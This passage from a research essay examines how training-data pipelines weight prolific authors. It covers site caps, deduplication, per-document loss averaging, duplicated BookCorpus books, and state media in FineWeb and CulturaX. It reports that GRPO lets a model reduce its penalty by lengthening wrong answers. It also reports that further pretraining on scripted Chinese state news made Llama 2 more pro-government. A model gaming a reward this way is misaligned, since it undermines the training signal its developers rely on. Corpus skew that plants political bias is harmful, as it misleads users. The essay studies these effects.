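Garg and colleagues also found that relevance falls as a crawl takes more pages from a host, which is a reason besides fairness to stop early. In the mathematics crawl, 39% of the first 500 pages from a host were relevant, compared with only about 15% of those after page 20,000. They suggest a limit of 2,000 pages per host for developers who care more about relevance than volume. In a second test, on astronomy, relevance fell only from 64.5% to 48.4% over 50,000 pages, so a single limit wouldn't suit every subject.

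### How concentrated the web is

Even the largest websites make up a small part of a general crawl. Common Crawl's figures for its December 2025 crawl cover about 2.2 billion pages, and the ten largest registered domains together supply 1.6% of them. The table shows some of the larger domains and how their pages are divided among hosts.

| Registered domain | Share of pages | Hosts | Average pages per host |
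|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 0.89% | 243,824 | 79 |
| wikipedia.org | 0.20% | 368 | 11,756 |
| fandom.com | 0.07% | 8,944 | 162 |
| europa.eu | 0.06% | 727 | 1,815 |
| substack.com | 0.01% | 41,284 | 6 |

The largest domain, blogspot.com, belongs to Google's Blogger service, and each blog on it normally has its own host. In an analysis of the April 2026 crawl, Hugging Face notes that blogging services rank highest because counting by registered domain combines all of a service's blogs. A cap of 10,000 pages per registered domain would cut Blogger's 19.4 million pages by 99.9%, while the same cap per host would remove nothing from an average blog.

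Filtering changes which sites are largest. In C4, the largest site is patents.google.com, which *What's In My Big Data?* puts at less than 0.05% of the corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) also ranks it first by number of tokens. Google publishes these patents, but many companies and their lawyers wrote them. The 25 largest sites also include open-access journals and Scribd, where many people publish books and documents.

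The sites with the most text are mostly collections of work by many people, so a cap that affected only those sites would reduce the weight of authors who may each have written very little. Even a site with 0.01% of the December crawl has more than 200,000 pages, which could be most of what has been written about a local dispute or a rare disease.

### Exclusion of Russian text in TildeOpen

Developers often remove an unwanted source altogether when they find too much text from it. Bergmanis and colleagues examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language of their raw data. They removed those with unsafe or low-quality material and used blocklists of domains linked to propaganda, including Russian state-controlled media.

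They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. To remove it, they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by words that tend to occur together. They then deleted every topic whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. In total, the content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

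A cap of a few thousand articles per outlet would have reduced the weight of the largest outlets and kept a sample of what they published. It would also have kept writing by Russian-language historians, by opponents of the war and by gay people about their own lives, which the topic filter may have removed along with the propaganda. The 5% figure doesn't show how much of the deleted text was propaganda.

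A cap limits the number of pages from a source regardless of their content, so a model could still learn false claims from a few thousand false articles per outlet. Exclusion makes more sense if the aim is to keep particular claims out of the training data. A cap is better suited to keeping a source in the corpus without letting it dominate.

For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues also remove sources with more than four subdomains, because these typically contain spam. If this means more than four different subdomains under one domain, the rule would remove large blogging services and most universities. Common Crawl tests for spam more carefully, by comparing a domain's number of subdomains with its rank. In 2021 the domain 6suqmv2.site was suspicious because it had almost a million known subdomains but a rank near 34 million. Blogspot.com had more than 5 million subdomains but ranked 24th.

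### The four contributors under a site cap

If a developer removes duplicates from the invented corpus, leaving one copy of the press release, and then keeps at most 100 documents per website, the blogger's site loses 900 of its 1,000 posts. The campaign loses none of its 2,000 texts, because it has exactly 100 on each of 20 sites. The effect on the essayists depends on whether they publish on 1,000 separate sites or on a single blog host that counts as one website. The table compares the two cases.

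| Contributor | Share before the cap | Share after, essayists on 1,000 sites | Share after, essayists on one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essayists | 55.5% | 74.1% | 22.2% |
| One blogger | 27.8% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| One press release | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| One campaign | 16.7% | 22.2% | 66.6% |

When the essayists publish on separate sites, the cap has much of the effect of a limit on authors. It reduces the blogger's weight from 500 times that of an essayist to 50 times. However, the campaign's share of the corpus rises by 5.5 percentage points because the rest of the corpus has shrunk.

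If the essayists all publish on one site, the cap deletes 900 of their 1,000 essays. The 100 essayists who remain each have four times their previous share of the corpus, and the others have none. A single campaign then supplies two thirds of the corpus.

A lower limit would reduce the campaign's share only until the campaign adapted. With a limit of 10 documents per site and the essayists on separate sites, its share would fall to 2.9%. If the campaign then spread the same 2,000 texts over 200 sites, its share would return to 23%.

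The blogger could also avoid a limit on documents by combining posts. Putting ten posts on each page would turn 1,000 posts into 100 pages of 10,000 tokens each, and all million tokens would pass. A limit of 100,000 tokens per site would prevent this. But it would not affect the campaign, whose sites have only 30,000 tokens each, and it would keep only 50 essays from a shared blog host.

### When a website stands for an author

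A website is a good substitute for an author when one person or organization writes nearly everything on it and publishes little elsewhere. Examples are a personal blog on its own domain and a company's site, if the company counts as one author whichever employee wrote each page. A site cap then works as a cap on the author, and it reduces the weight of authors who publish more than the limit.

Some blogging and newsletter services give each writer a subdomain, so the host can identify the author but the registered domain, which all the writers share, can't. Data Scout's results suggest that hosts under one domain can be quite different publications. In a test that started from 82 mathematical hosts, 28.5% of pages on those hosts were relevant, compared with 1.3% of pages elsewhere on the same registered domains. But subdomains are nearly free to create, so a cap on hosts alone would be easy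 to evade. A developer could count by host on services known to have many independent writers and by registered domain everywhere else, but would need a reliable list of those services.

A cap on a website does not limit each author separately on forums, newspapers, Wikipedia or other services where all writers are on one host. The writers share one allowance, and a prolific writer may take up much of it. Website caps also do not limit the total from an author who uses many sites, such as a freelance journalist with articles in 30 newspapers or a campaign with 20 domains.

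Ownership records or links between sites could help group domains that belong together. Common Crawl uses links this way against spam. After identifying a few domains in a spam network, it finds others by looking for a group of domains that link densely to one another. The campaign could avoid being grouped by links if it didn't link its sites, and the journalist's newspapers have different owners. To treat either as one author, a developer would need information about who wrote each page.

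## Equal weight per document in the training loss

Averaging the loss within each document before averaging across documents requires only the document boundaries. It doesn't require the page addresses needed for a cap on websites, or the names that would be needed for a cap on authors.

### Three ways to average

Let ℓ be a document's length in tokens and L the sum of the losses on its tokens. With both sums running over all documents, the two usual averages are:

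> token mean = Σ L ÷ Σ ℓ
>
> document mean = Σ (L ÷ ℓ) ÷ number of documents

Suppose a corpus has one document of 100 tokens and another of 10,000. Under the token mean, the short document gets about 1% of the weight (100 of the 10,100 terms). Under the document mean, each document gets 50%, so a token in the short document counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one.

*Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), which describes a family of image and text models, gives each token in a document of ℓ tokens a weight of 1/√ℓ. The document's total weight is therefore the square root of its length, a compromise between weighting all tokens equally and weighting all documents equally.

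| Average | Weight of each token | 100-token document | 10,000-token document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| Square root | 1/√ℓ | 9% | 91% |
| Document mean | 1/ℓ | 50% | 50% |

*Moby-Dick* has the weight of about 1,160 median web pages under the token mean. It would have the weight of 34 under square-root weighting and of one under the document mean.

Weighting documents equally does not change the number of copies. If a developer used the document mean without removing duplicates, the 500 copies of the press release would be 500 of the invented corpus's 4,500 documents and would have 11.1% of the weight, slightly more than the 10% they have under the token mean.

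### Why pretraining uses the token mean

Developers pack documents into sequences of equal length, so the training program averages the loss over the tokens in a batch and doesn't need a record of which document each token came from. If a document is split across several batches, the program can't compute the document's mean loss from any one of them.

Some developers keep track of the boundaries. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first language model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. The training program splits each packed sequence wherever a document ends, so the model can't use one document to predict the next. On a single test GPU, this ran about 2% slower than training without the split. A program could use the same boundaries to average the loss within each piece, but a piece isn't always a whole document. *Moby-Dick*, cut into 35 fragments, would count as 35 documents unless the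 developer had recorded its full length first.

One stronger reason to keep the token mean is that equal document weighting uses compute inefficiently. In the two-document corpus, the long document contains 99% of the tokens but would supply only half of the weight in the loss. A developer could achieve a similar balance with much less compute by taking one passage of equal length from each document, although the model would then never train on a long text in full.

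Another reason is that the document mean distorts what the model learns about length. Suppose the two documents have the same first 99 tokens. The short one then ends, with an end marker as its 100th token, while the long one continues. At that point the best prediction works out as follows:

1. Under the token mean, both outcomes have equal weight, so the model should give a 50% chance that the text ends.
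2. Under the document mean, the ending has a weight of 1/100 and the continuation has a weight of 1/10,000. The best prediction is a 99% chance of ending.
3. Under the square root, the weights are 1/10 and 1/100, and the best prediction is 91%.

A model trained with the document mean would therefore predict the end of a text too early. *Expanding Performance Boundaries* similarly reports that, when training on questions and answers, averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers can make a model favor short responses.

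Long documents are also the only ones that can contain text that depends on a passage thousands of tokens earlier. Helm and colleagues gave the tokens in such text extra weight while extending the range of Llama-3 8B, an open model, from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Their best scheme for long texts raised the model's average on long-context tests from 67.12 to 68.45, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, from 63.44 to 60.24. The document mean would instead take weight away from the documents that contain such text.

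### Batches that shift the weights by accident

Packed batches normally have the same number of tokens, but when the number varies, a developer can move toward the document mean unintentionally. The speech study *Rethinking Length-Based Training* trained a model of 87 million parameters on recordings cut into chunks of at most 257 tokens. Each batch had 64 chunks, and the program averaged the loss over the tokens in each batch. With random batches, the number of tokens per batch hardly varied. When the study instead grouped chunks of similar length for the first pass through the data, tokens in the shortest quarter of chunks had, on average, 2.87 times the weight of tokens in the longest quarter.

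If all 64 chunks in a batch are equally long, each contributes 1/64 of the batch's average, whether they are 20 tokens long or 250. Since every batch counts equally, every chunk has the same weight, and the ordinary batch average is therefore a mean over chunks.

Grouping the data by length reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 31.857 to 31.682 on average over eight runs, probably because it changed the token weights. The benefit disappeared when the program divided every batch's loss by the same constant, which restored equal weight per token. The grouped runs then scored 31.880 and the random ones 31.856, a difference that could easily be chance.

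This is also the closest thing to a test of the document mean on a next-token model trained from scratch, and equal weight per chunk did slightly better, by about 0.6%. It is weak evidence about text because the altered weights lasted for one pass out of as many as twelve, and the longest chunk was about as long as a median web page. The optimizer also rescales gradients, so 2.87 times the weight in the loss doesn't mean 2.87 times the effect on the model. When the study grouped chunks by length in every pass, perplexity rose to 33.075, though this may be because each batch was then too uniform.

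### Fine-tuning on packed examples

The choice of average matters more in fine-tuning, where developers train a pretrained model on example questions and answers. The loss usually covers only the answers, and each example is a natural unit to average over.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about texts of up to 64,000 tokens. To save time, they packed about 12 examples into each sequence. They noticed that the usual loss calculation then averaged within each pack first and then across packs, which produced neither of the two averages. Suppose one pack contains a single long example and another contains nine short ones with answers of equal length. The long example gets half of the weight and each short one gets 5.6%, whereas equal weighting would give each of the ten 10%.

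The correction multiplies each example's total loss L by K/(ℓM), where K is the number of packs, M is the number of examples and ℓ is the number of tokens in that example's answer. The program sums these terms within each pack, then averages the sums over the K packs. K cancels, leaving Σ(L/ℓ)/M, which is the document mean with examples in place of documents.

The table gives their results for two models. The top row is a test of 50 questions about long texts, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. The other rows use a scale of 0 to 100.

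| Test | ChatGLM3-6B, packed | ChatGLM3-6B, equal weights | Llama-2-7B, packed | Llama-2-7B, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat | 5.76 | 6.21 | 5.89 | 6.10 |
| Questions on one document | 65.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| Questions on several documents | 45.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Summaries | 42.8 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 43.1 |

Bai and colleagues emphasize the gains of 8% and 4% on LongBench-Chat, but the test has only fifty questions, and other details of training changed the scores just as much. Sorting the examples by length instead of packing them, with no correction to the weights, gave the worst result for ChatGLM3-6B (5.40) and the best for Llama-2-7B (6.38).

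*LongWriter* (2024), which aimed to train models that can write more than 10,000 words at a time, came to the opposite conclusion. Averaging the loss within each example first gave tokens in long answers far less weight than tokens in short ones, and the resulting models did worse at long writing tasks, so *LongWriter* used the token mean. The two findings are compatible because the length is in different parts of the examples. In *LongAlign*, most of it is in the texts that the questions are about, which carry no loss, so equal weighting took little weight away from its long examples. In *LongWriter*, the length was in the answers.

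A test on a model that reads text in images fits the same pattern. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a middle stage of training with 8.8 million examples, in which each kind of task supplied between 16% and 23% of the examples. Tasks with long answers, such as transcribing a whole document, still made up most of the tokens. The developers trained one version with equal weight per token and another with equal weight per example. Equal weight per example did better on tasks with short answers, such as picking out key information from a form. Each method seems to help most with the texts it weights more heavily, as one would expect.

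Other developers weight each example by the square root of its length. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) reports that its fine-tuning examples differ in length by a factor of up to a hundred. It uses the square root because long examples dominate an average over tokens, while equal weight per example encourages brevity. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots and other machines, uses the same weighting for much the same reason.

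### Answers in reinforcement learning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. The standard form of GRPO, a widely used method, averages the loss within each answer first. A later variant, DAPO, averages it over all tokens. Dr. GRPO, another variant, divides each answer's total loss by a fixed maximum length, so every token has the same weight and a longer answer has more total weight.

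*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two equally good answers, one of 4 tokens and one of 7. Under GRPO, each token in the short answer gets a gradient of 0.25, and each token in the long answer gets 0.14. DAPO and Dr. GRPO give every token in both answers the same gradient. According to the book, the balance between short and long answers can reverse if the program sums gradients over several small batches before updating the model.

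GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all of its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a hundredth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits Dr. GRPO with finding and removing a bias toward longer answers.

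Measurements of the averaging rule alone are harder to find. Verma recounts that DAPO's developers reported beating an earlier reasoning model on AIME, a mathematics competition, with half the training steps, while a plain GRPO baseline scored far lower and collapsed. But besides adopting the token mean, DAPO changed how far one update may move the model, which questions it uses and how it treats overlong answers, so the result doesn't show how much the token mean contributed.

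These results also don't show what the document mean would do in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the texts it learns from, so a bias in the weights changes the length of its next answers, which then become training data. Training also makes some of those texts less likely. In pretraining, the documents' lengths are fixed, and training only makes their tokens more likely.

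### The nearest cases in pretraining

No published pretraining run of a text-only, next-token model seems to have used the plain document mean. The nearest case is *InternVL3.5* (2025), which uses the square root in a pretraining stage that combines images and text, with about two sevenths of the data being text alone. The formula counts the tokens in a training sample, which need not be a whole document. Its stated purpose is to avoid a bias toward longer or shorter responses and is unrelated to authorship.

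The loss is traditionally averaged differently for models that learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) includes code for training such models on packed data. The code separates the packed sequences, averages the loss within each, and then averages across them. A comment in the code describes the averaging within each sequence as standard. A long text cut into ten sequences would still have ten times the weight of a text that fits into one.

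So the effect of the document mean on a large text model is unknown, but its effect on weight shares can be calculated.

### The four contributors with equal weight per document

After a developer has removed duplicates from the invented corpus, 4,001 documents remain. The table compares the shares under the three averages.

| Contributor | Documents | Tokens per document | Token mean | Square root | Document mean |
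|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essayists | 1,000 | 2,000 | 55.5% | 40.3% | 25% |
| One blogger | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27.8% | 28.5% | 25% |
| One press release | 1 | 800 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| One campaign | 2,000 | 300 | 16.7% | 31.2% | 50% |

The campaign gains the most because its texts are the shortest. The blogger's share falls a little, but the essayists' share falls further because an essay is twice as long as a post. The blogger's weight rises from 500 to 1,000 times that of a single essayist, and the campaign's rises from 300 to 2,000 times.

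Giving each document equal weight caps its influence on the loss, so adding pages to a book would not add to the book's weight. This limits people who write long texts but favors people who publish many short ones, because an author's total weight is proportional to their number of documents. Unlike SoftDedup, which weights text by its commonness, equal weighting ignores wording.

An author can also increase a document's weight by splitting it. Dividing it into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by k under the document mean and by √k under the square root, but leaves it unchanged under the token mean. If the blogger cut every post into four pages of 250 tokens, the blogger's share would rise from 25% to 57% under the document mean, or from 28% to 44% under the square root.

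The way text is divided into documents can change its weight even when nobody intends it to. A magazine that spreads an article over five pages to show more advertisements would get five times the weight for it. A forum that puts a long discussion on one page would lose weight, and its 200 participants would together get only as much as a single recipe. The developer's choices would matter too, such as whether to store a novel as one document or as 40 chapters. The usual practice of taking the mean over tokens has the advantage that these decisions don't affect anyone's share.

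The document mean works better combined with a cap on websites. With a limit of 100 documents per site, the blogger no longer gains by merging posts, because a merged page has no more weight than a single post. Splitting posts doesn't help either once the site has reached its limit. If the essayists publish on separate sites, the two rules together limit the blogger to 3.2% of the weight, however the blogger divides the text. The campaign's 2,000 messages, at 100 on each of 20 sites, would then have 64.5%.

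## One author, many different texts

Keeping one copy of each text limits authors whom others repost, and a cap on websites limits authors who stay on one site. Neither limits an author who writes many different texts and publishes them in many places. This gap would matter little if nearly everyone with an outsized share of a corpus owed it to copying. The case for leaving things as they are has three steps:

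1. Authors with an outsized weight share get most of it from copies of their texts.
2. Standard pipelines remove copies.
3. Standard pipelines therefore already limit prolific authors.

The second step is only partly true, because many edited reprints escape matching and FineWeb's rule keeps a copy in every snapshot. But even perfect removal of copies would limit prolific authors only if the first step holds. One way to test that step is to compare two authors and split the difference between their weights into three ratios:

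> weight of A ÷ weight of B = ratio of distinct texts × ratio of average lengths × ratio of average copies

(This is exact if longer texts count proportionally more in the average number of copies.)

In the invented corpus, the press release has 200 times the weight of a single essay (1 × 0.4 × 500), and the blogger has 500 times the weight (1,000 × 0.5 × 1). Perfect deduplication sets the last factor to 1 and doesn't change the other two, so the first step is in effect a claim that real prolific authors resemble the press release more than the blogger.

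Some prolific authors owe most of their share of a corpus to copies of the same texts, as the wire services did in Silcock and colleagues' newspaper data. But wire services sell their articles for reprinting, so they are close to the best case for the argument that deduplication limits prolific authors.

### Free books on Smashwords

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that Google used to train its language model BERT and OpenAI used to train its GPT models. Its creators reported collecting 11,038 free books of at least 20,000 words from the website Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found only 7,185 different books among them.

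| Copies of a book | Number of books | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |

Nearly all the extra copies were identical, and they seem to come from the collection sorting books into folders by genre. A novel listed as both a thriller and science fiction could appear in both folders, which doubled its weight. Keeping one copy of each book would remove 35% of the files, and books that originally had only one copy would rise from 39% of the files to 59%. No book had more than five copies, so duplication could give an author at most five times the weight of someone who had written the same amount.

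Differences in output are larger. BookCorpus doesn't record who wrote each book, so Bandy and Vincent collected the public listings on Smashwords in April 2021. These included 65,556 free books by 29,272 authors, totaling 1.77 billion words. The 10% of authors with the most words wrote 59% of the total. They averaged about 357,000 words each, 13 times the average of 28,000 for everyone else. Each book's address appears only once in the listings, so duplicate copies account for little or none of that difference.

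BookCorpus would have about 3,200 authors if it had the same ratio of authors to books. (Bandy and Vincent give 3,490, but they swapped two digits in the number of books.) If output varied as much among these authors as among those on the site, about 320 people would have written 59% of the text. The true figure may differ, because the average free book on Smashwords had 27,000 words and BookCorpus's minimum length would have excluded many of the shorter ones.

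Equal weight per document would reduce this skew somewhat. If every book counted equally, the tenth of authors with 59% of the words would have at most 43% of the weight, because the tenth with the most books had 43% of the books.

A top tenth of nearly 3,000 people also hides the most prolific authors. Bandy and Vincent mention "super-authors" on Smashwords who have published thousands of books, though elsewhere in the paper they say hundreds. An author with 1,000 free books of average length would have 27 million words, or 1.5% of the free text on the site. The same books would make up roughly 0.00015% of a corpus the size of Beam's. Such an author could noticeably affect a small collection of books, or what a model learns about a minor genre, but would hardly affect a whole training mix.

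### Works per author

Larger catalogues give averages but not the share of the most prolific authors. *Canons in the Shadows* (Mazières and Poibeau) describes an unfinished project to catalogue the books in Library Genesis and Z-Library, two "shadow libraries" that distribute many books without permission. Court cases have revealed that Meta and Anthropic used such libraries. The project uses two public catalogues to link each edition to a work and an author.

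| Catalogue | Authors | Works | Editions | Works per author | Editions per work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Library | 14.1 million | 39.1 million | 53.6 million | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Goodreads | 2.2 million | 4.8 million | 28.1 million | 2.2 | 5.9 |

An average of 2.8 works per author is compatible with almost any distribution. Ten authors with 28 works between them might have about three each, or one might have 19 and the others one each. The averages also include some translators and illustrators, because the catalogues sometimes list them as authors.

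Multiple editions give the argument some support. Each file in a shadow library is an edition, so a popular novel could enter a corpus several times, and removing the extra copies would then reduce its author's weight. Mazières and Poibeau have not yet matched the 11 million e-books to works, so it isn't known how often this happens. Two editions of a novel should usually share enough wording for MinHash to match them, unless one is a translation or a poor scan.

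Nobody seems to have published what share of the pretraining text from Wikipedia, forums and code comes from the most active contributors. Counting this would be easier than on the open web, because these services usually record who made each edit, post or change. The count would still need a rule for dividing a page among its writers, since hundreds of people may have worked on one encyclopedia article.

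### State media in FineWeb

Institutions can publish far more than individuals. One example is state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They range from public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, to outlets that follow the government's line, such as Russia's RT. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the web addresses of such outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb2. They found 118 million pages in 114 languages and released them as the WorldStateMedia dataset.

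Many of these pages are repeats of the same article from different snapshots. Keeping only the latest version from each address leaves 58 million. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found 59% were identical. The rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

Almost all the repetition is in English, where the number of pages falls from 79 million to 21 million, compared with a fall from 39 million to 37 million in other languages. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but one would expect it if FineWeb2's builders had compared documents across snapshots and FineWeb's had not.

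State media pages recur from one snapshot to the next, but so do other websites' pages. Keeping one document per address removes 73% of English state media pages, and it removed 71.5% of the tokens in Penedo and colleagues' test on FineWeb. If both figures applied to one corpus, state media's share would fall by only about 7%, for instance from 0.30% to 0.28%. The comparison is rough because one figure is for pages and the other for tokens, and the two studies used different editions of FineWeb. Still, it suggests that being copied more than other websites adds little to state media's relative weight.

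The dataset has 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media and 160,000 from Ukrainian state media, a ratio of about 52 to 1. For a closer study, Li and colleagues used a smaller set of articles from controlled outlets, with one version per web address. This set had 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine, or about 53 to 1. Removing repeats therefore seems to have barely changed Russia's advantage.

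That advantage extends to particular subjects. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract factual claims from the English articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of these contained claims only from Russian outlets. Ten topics concerned Crimea, and in most of them Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the claims. These shares cover only the two countries' controlled outlets, so they don't show how much of all English text about Crimea is Russian. Article counts were much closer in the countries' own languages, at 31,000 and 17,951.

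A per-site cap could reduce this imbalance, because four sites supplied more than 99% of Russia's English articles, and RT alone supplied almost half. Deduplication can't reduce it, because the articles are different texts.

### Small languages

State media make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. Li and colleagues note that the share would be higher among news pages alone, but do not calculate it. In some languages with little text on the web, state media's share of all pages is many times as large.

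| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

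(Li and colleagues have no rating for some outlets, so the part that isn't from controlled outlets is not always from independent ones.)

State media have only about 30,000 pages in Uyghur, compared with some 7 million in Russian, but their share is nearly 18 times as large in Uyghur because others have published so little in the language. Copies are unlikely to explain this, since removing repeated addresses cuts the dataset's non-English pages by only about 5%, although the figure for Uyghur alone could be different.

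By the same numbers, a cap that suits English might miss the authors with the largest shares. A limit of 50,000 pages per website would leave every Uyghur state media page in the corpus. A limit on an outlet's share of its language would catch them, but it would delete some of the little text available in that language. In Norwegian Nynorsk, it would mainly affect independent public broadcasters.

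### Outlets that leave the crawl

An author's share can also rise because other authors leave. Li and colleagues divided the state outlets into "controlled" and "independent" using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on their funding, ownership and editorial control. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in the first crawl of 2013 and 93% in mid-2025.

The next table estimates the number of pages behind these percentages. The estimates multiply rounded shares, so they are approximate.

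| English FineWeb | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| Share from state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Pages from controlled outlets | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Pages from independent outlets | 470,000 | 21,000 |

Controlled outlets ended with only slightly more pages per crawl than they started with, while independent outlets lost about 95% of theirs. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

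The change came in two main steps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. From 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second step to publishers asking web crawlers to stay away. Many news organizations now do this because they don't want AI companies to use their articles without payment, but an outlet that exists to spread a government's views has little reason to do the same.

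Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although outlets' ratings changed during this period. This matters most for the US agency behind Voice of America, which went from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the figure still rises from 33% to 82%, so the reclassification explains only a small part of the increase.

Deduplication can't correct for missing outlets. A cap on each outlet would stop controlled outlets from adding weight as they publish more, but it wouldn't bring back the independent outlets' articles.

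### Scripted articles in CulturaX

WorldStateMedia contains only pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, instead looked for state media's wording wherever it appeared. They started with two collections of Chinese news:

- 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to scripts from the central government. Both Communist Party newspapers and commercial ones had printed them.
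- 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched at least one article. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

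Waight and colleagues note that there are about 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio compares document counts and does not measure how much of Wikipedia matches. CulturaX has only about 76,000 pages from Chinese Wikipedia, and developers often add Wikipedia as a separate source, so the ratio in a finished training mix could be much lower.

The matches include partial copies. Waight and colleagues measured overlap with cosine similarity on five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats within a text, this is the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' sequence counts. They counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match, because at that level human annotators generally suspected that part of one document came from the other or that both had a common source.

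Waight and colleagues describe CulturaX as cleaned and deduplicated. The threshold of 0.2 is so low that most deduplication rules would keep many of the matches. The next table applies FineWeb's rule, a common one, to several kinds of overlap.

| Overlap between a web page and a scripted article | Cosine similarity | Jaccard similarity | Chance that FineWeb's rule matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
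| Same length, one fifth of sequences shared | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1 in 3 million |
| Same length, half shared | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Same length, nine tenths shared | 0.9 | 0.82 | 96% |
| Whole article inside a page 25 times as long | 0.2 | 0.04 | Practically none |

The study thus weakens the second step of the argument more than the first. A government department wrote a script, other people repeated all or part of it, and millions of pages with some of that wording remained in a deduplicated corpus. The corpus has more than four matching pages for every article in the two collections. A rule that removed repeated passages instead of whole documents might have caught many of these pages, but Waight and colleagues did not test one.

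Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Twelve percent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which is also the share of Chinese FineWeb2 pages that Li and colleagues found on state media sites. The corpora and the lists of sites differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that counting an institution's text by website can miss most of it, and that a cap on those websites would leave most of it uncapped.

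Waight and colleagues also tested whether commercial models had memorized this wording. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. Models tend to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, so some of this wording probably remained in several places after whatever deduplication the developers did.

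### Further training on scripted news

To measure what this text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese. The experiment had four steps:

1. They assembled three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random documents from CulturaX that belonged to neither group.
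2. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, up to 64,000 documents, and saved a version after every 6,400.
3. They gave each version standard training in English to follow instructions.
4. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and counted how often its answer was more favorable to the government than the original model's.

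The figure would be about 50% if the extra documents had no effect, but it was almost 80% after training on 6,400 scripted articles. The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but by less. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 random documents both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

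The scripted articles and the other state-controlled news had the same topics and dates, so something about the scripted articles themselves, such as their more consistent wording or stronger praise, must account for the difference.

The experiment can't show how much the scripted text in an ordinary corpus affects a model. The scripted articles made up all the text in the last stage of pretraining, whereas in CulturaX the matching pages are 1.64% of the Chinese documents and are mixed with everything else. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of varied texts from the effect of repeated ones. Several newspapers may print the same script, so the 6,400 scripted articles could include several versions of the same script. To test the three-step argument, researchers could train one model on all the versions and another on one version of each script, then compare the models' answers.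 Neither Waight and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared models trained with and without deduplication.

Evidence from commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to the government 75% of the time. For questions on other topics, the figure was about 50%. In a wider test of 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favorably in the country's own language if its press was less free.

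These results are consistent with state media affecting training data, but other causes could contribute regardless of how often anyone copied a script. People writing in Chinese might view China more favorably for reasons of their own, and censorship removes criticism that would otherwise be in the corpus.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that few others write in and that is scarce in the training data. Deduplication mainly addresses the consistent phrasing, and only where whole documents or long passages match.

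### Institutions as authors

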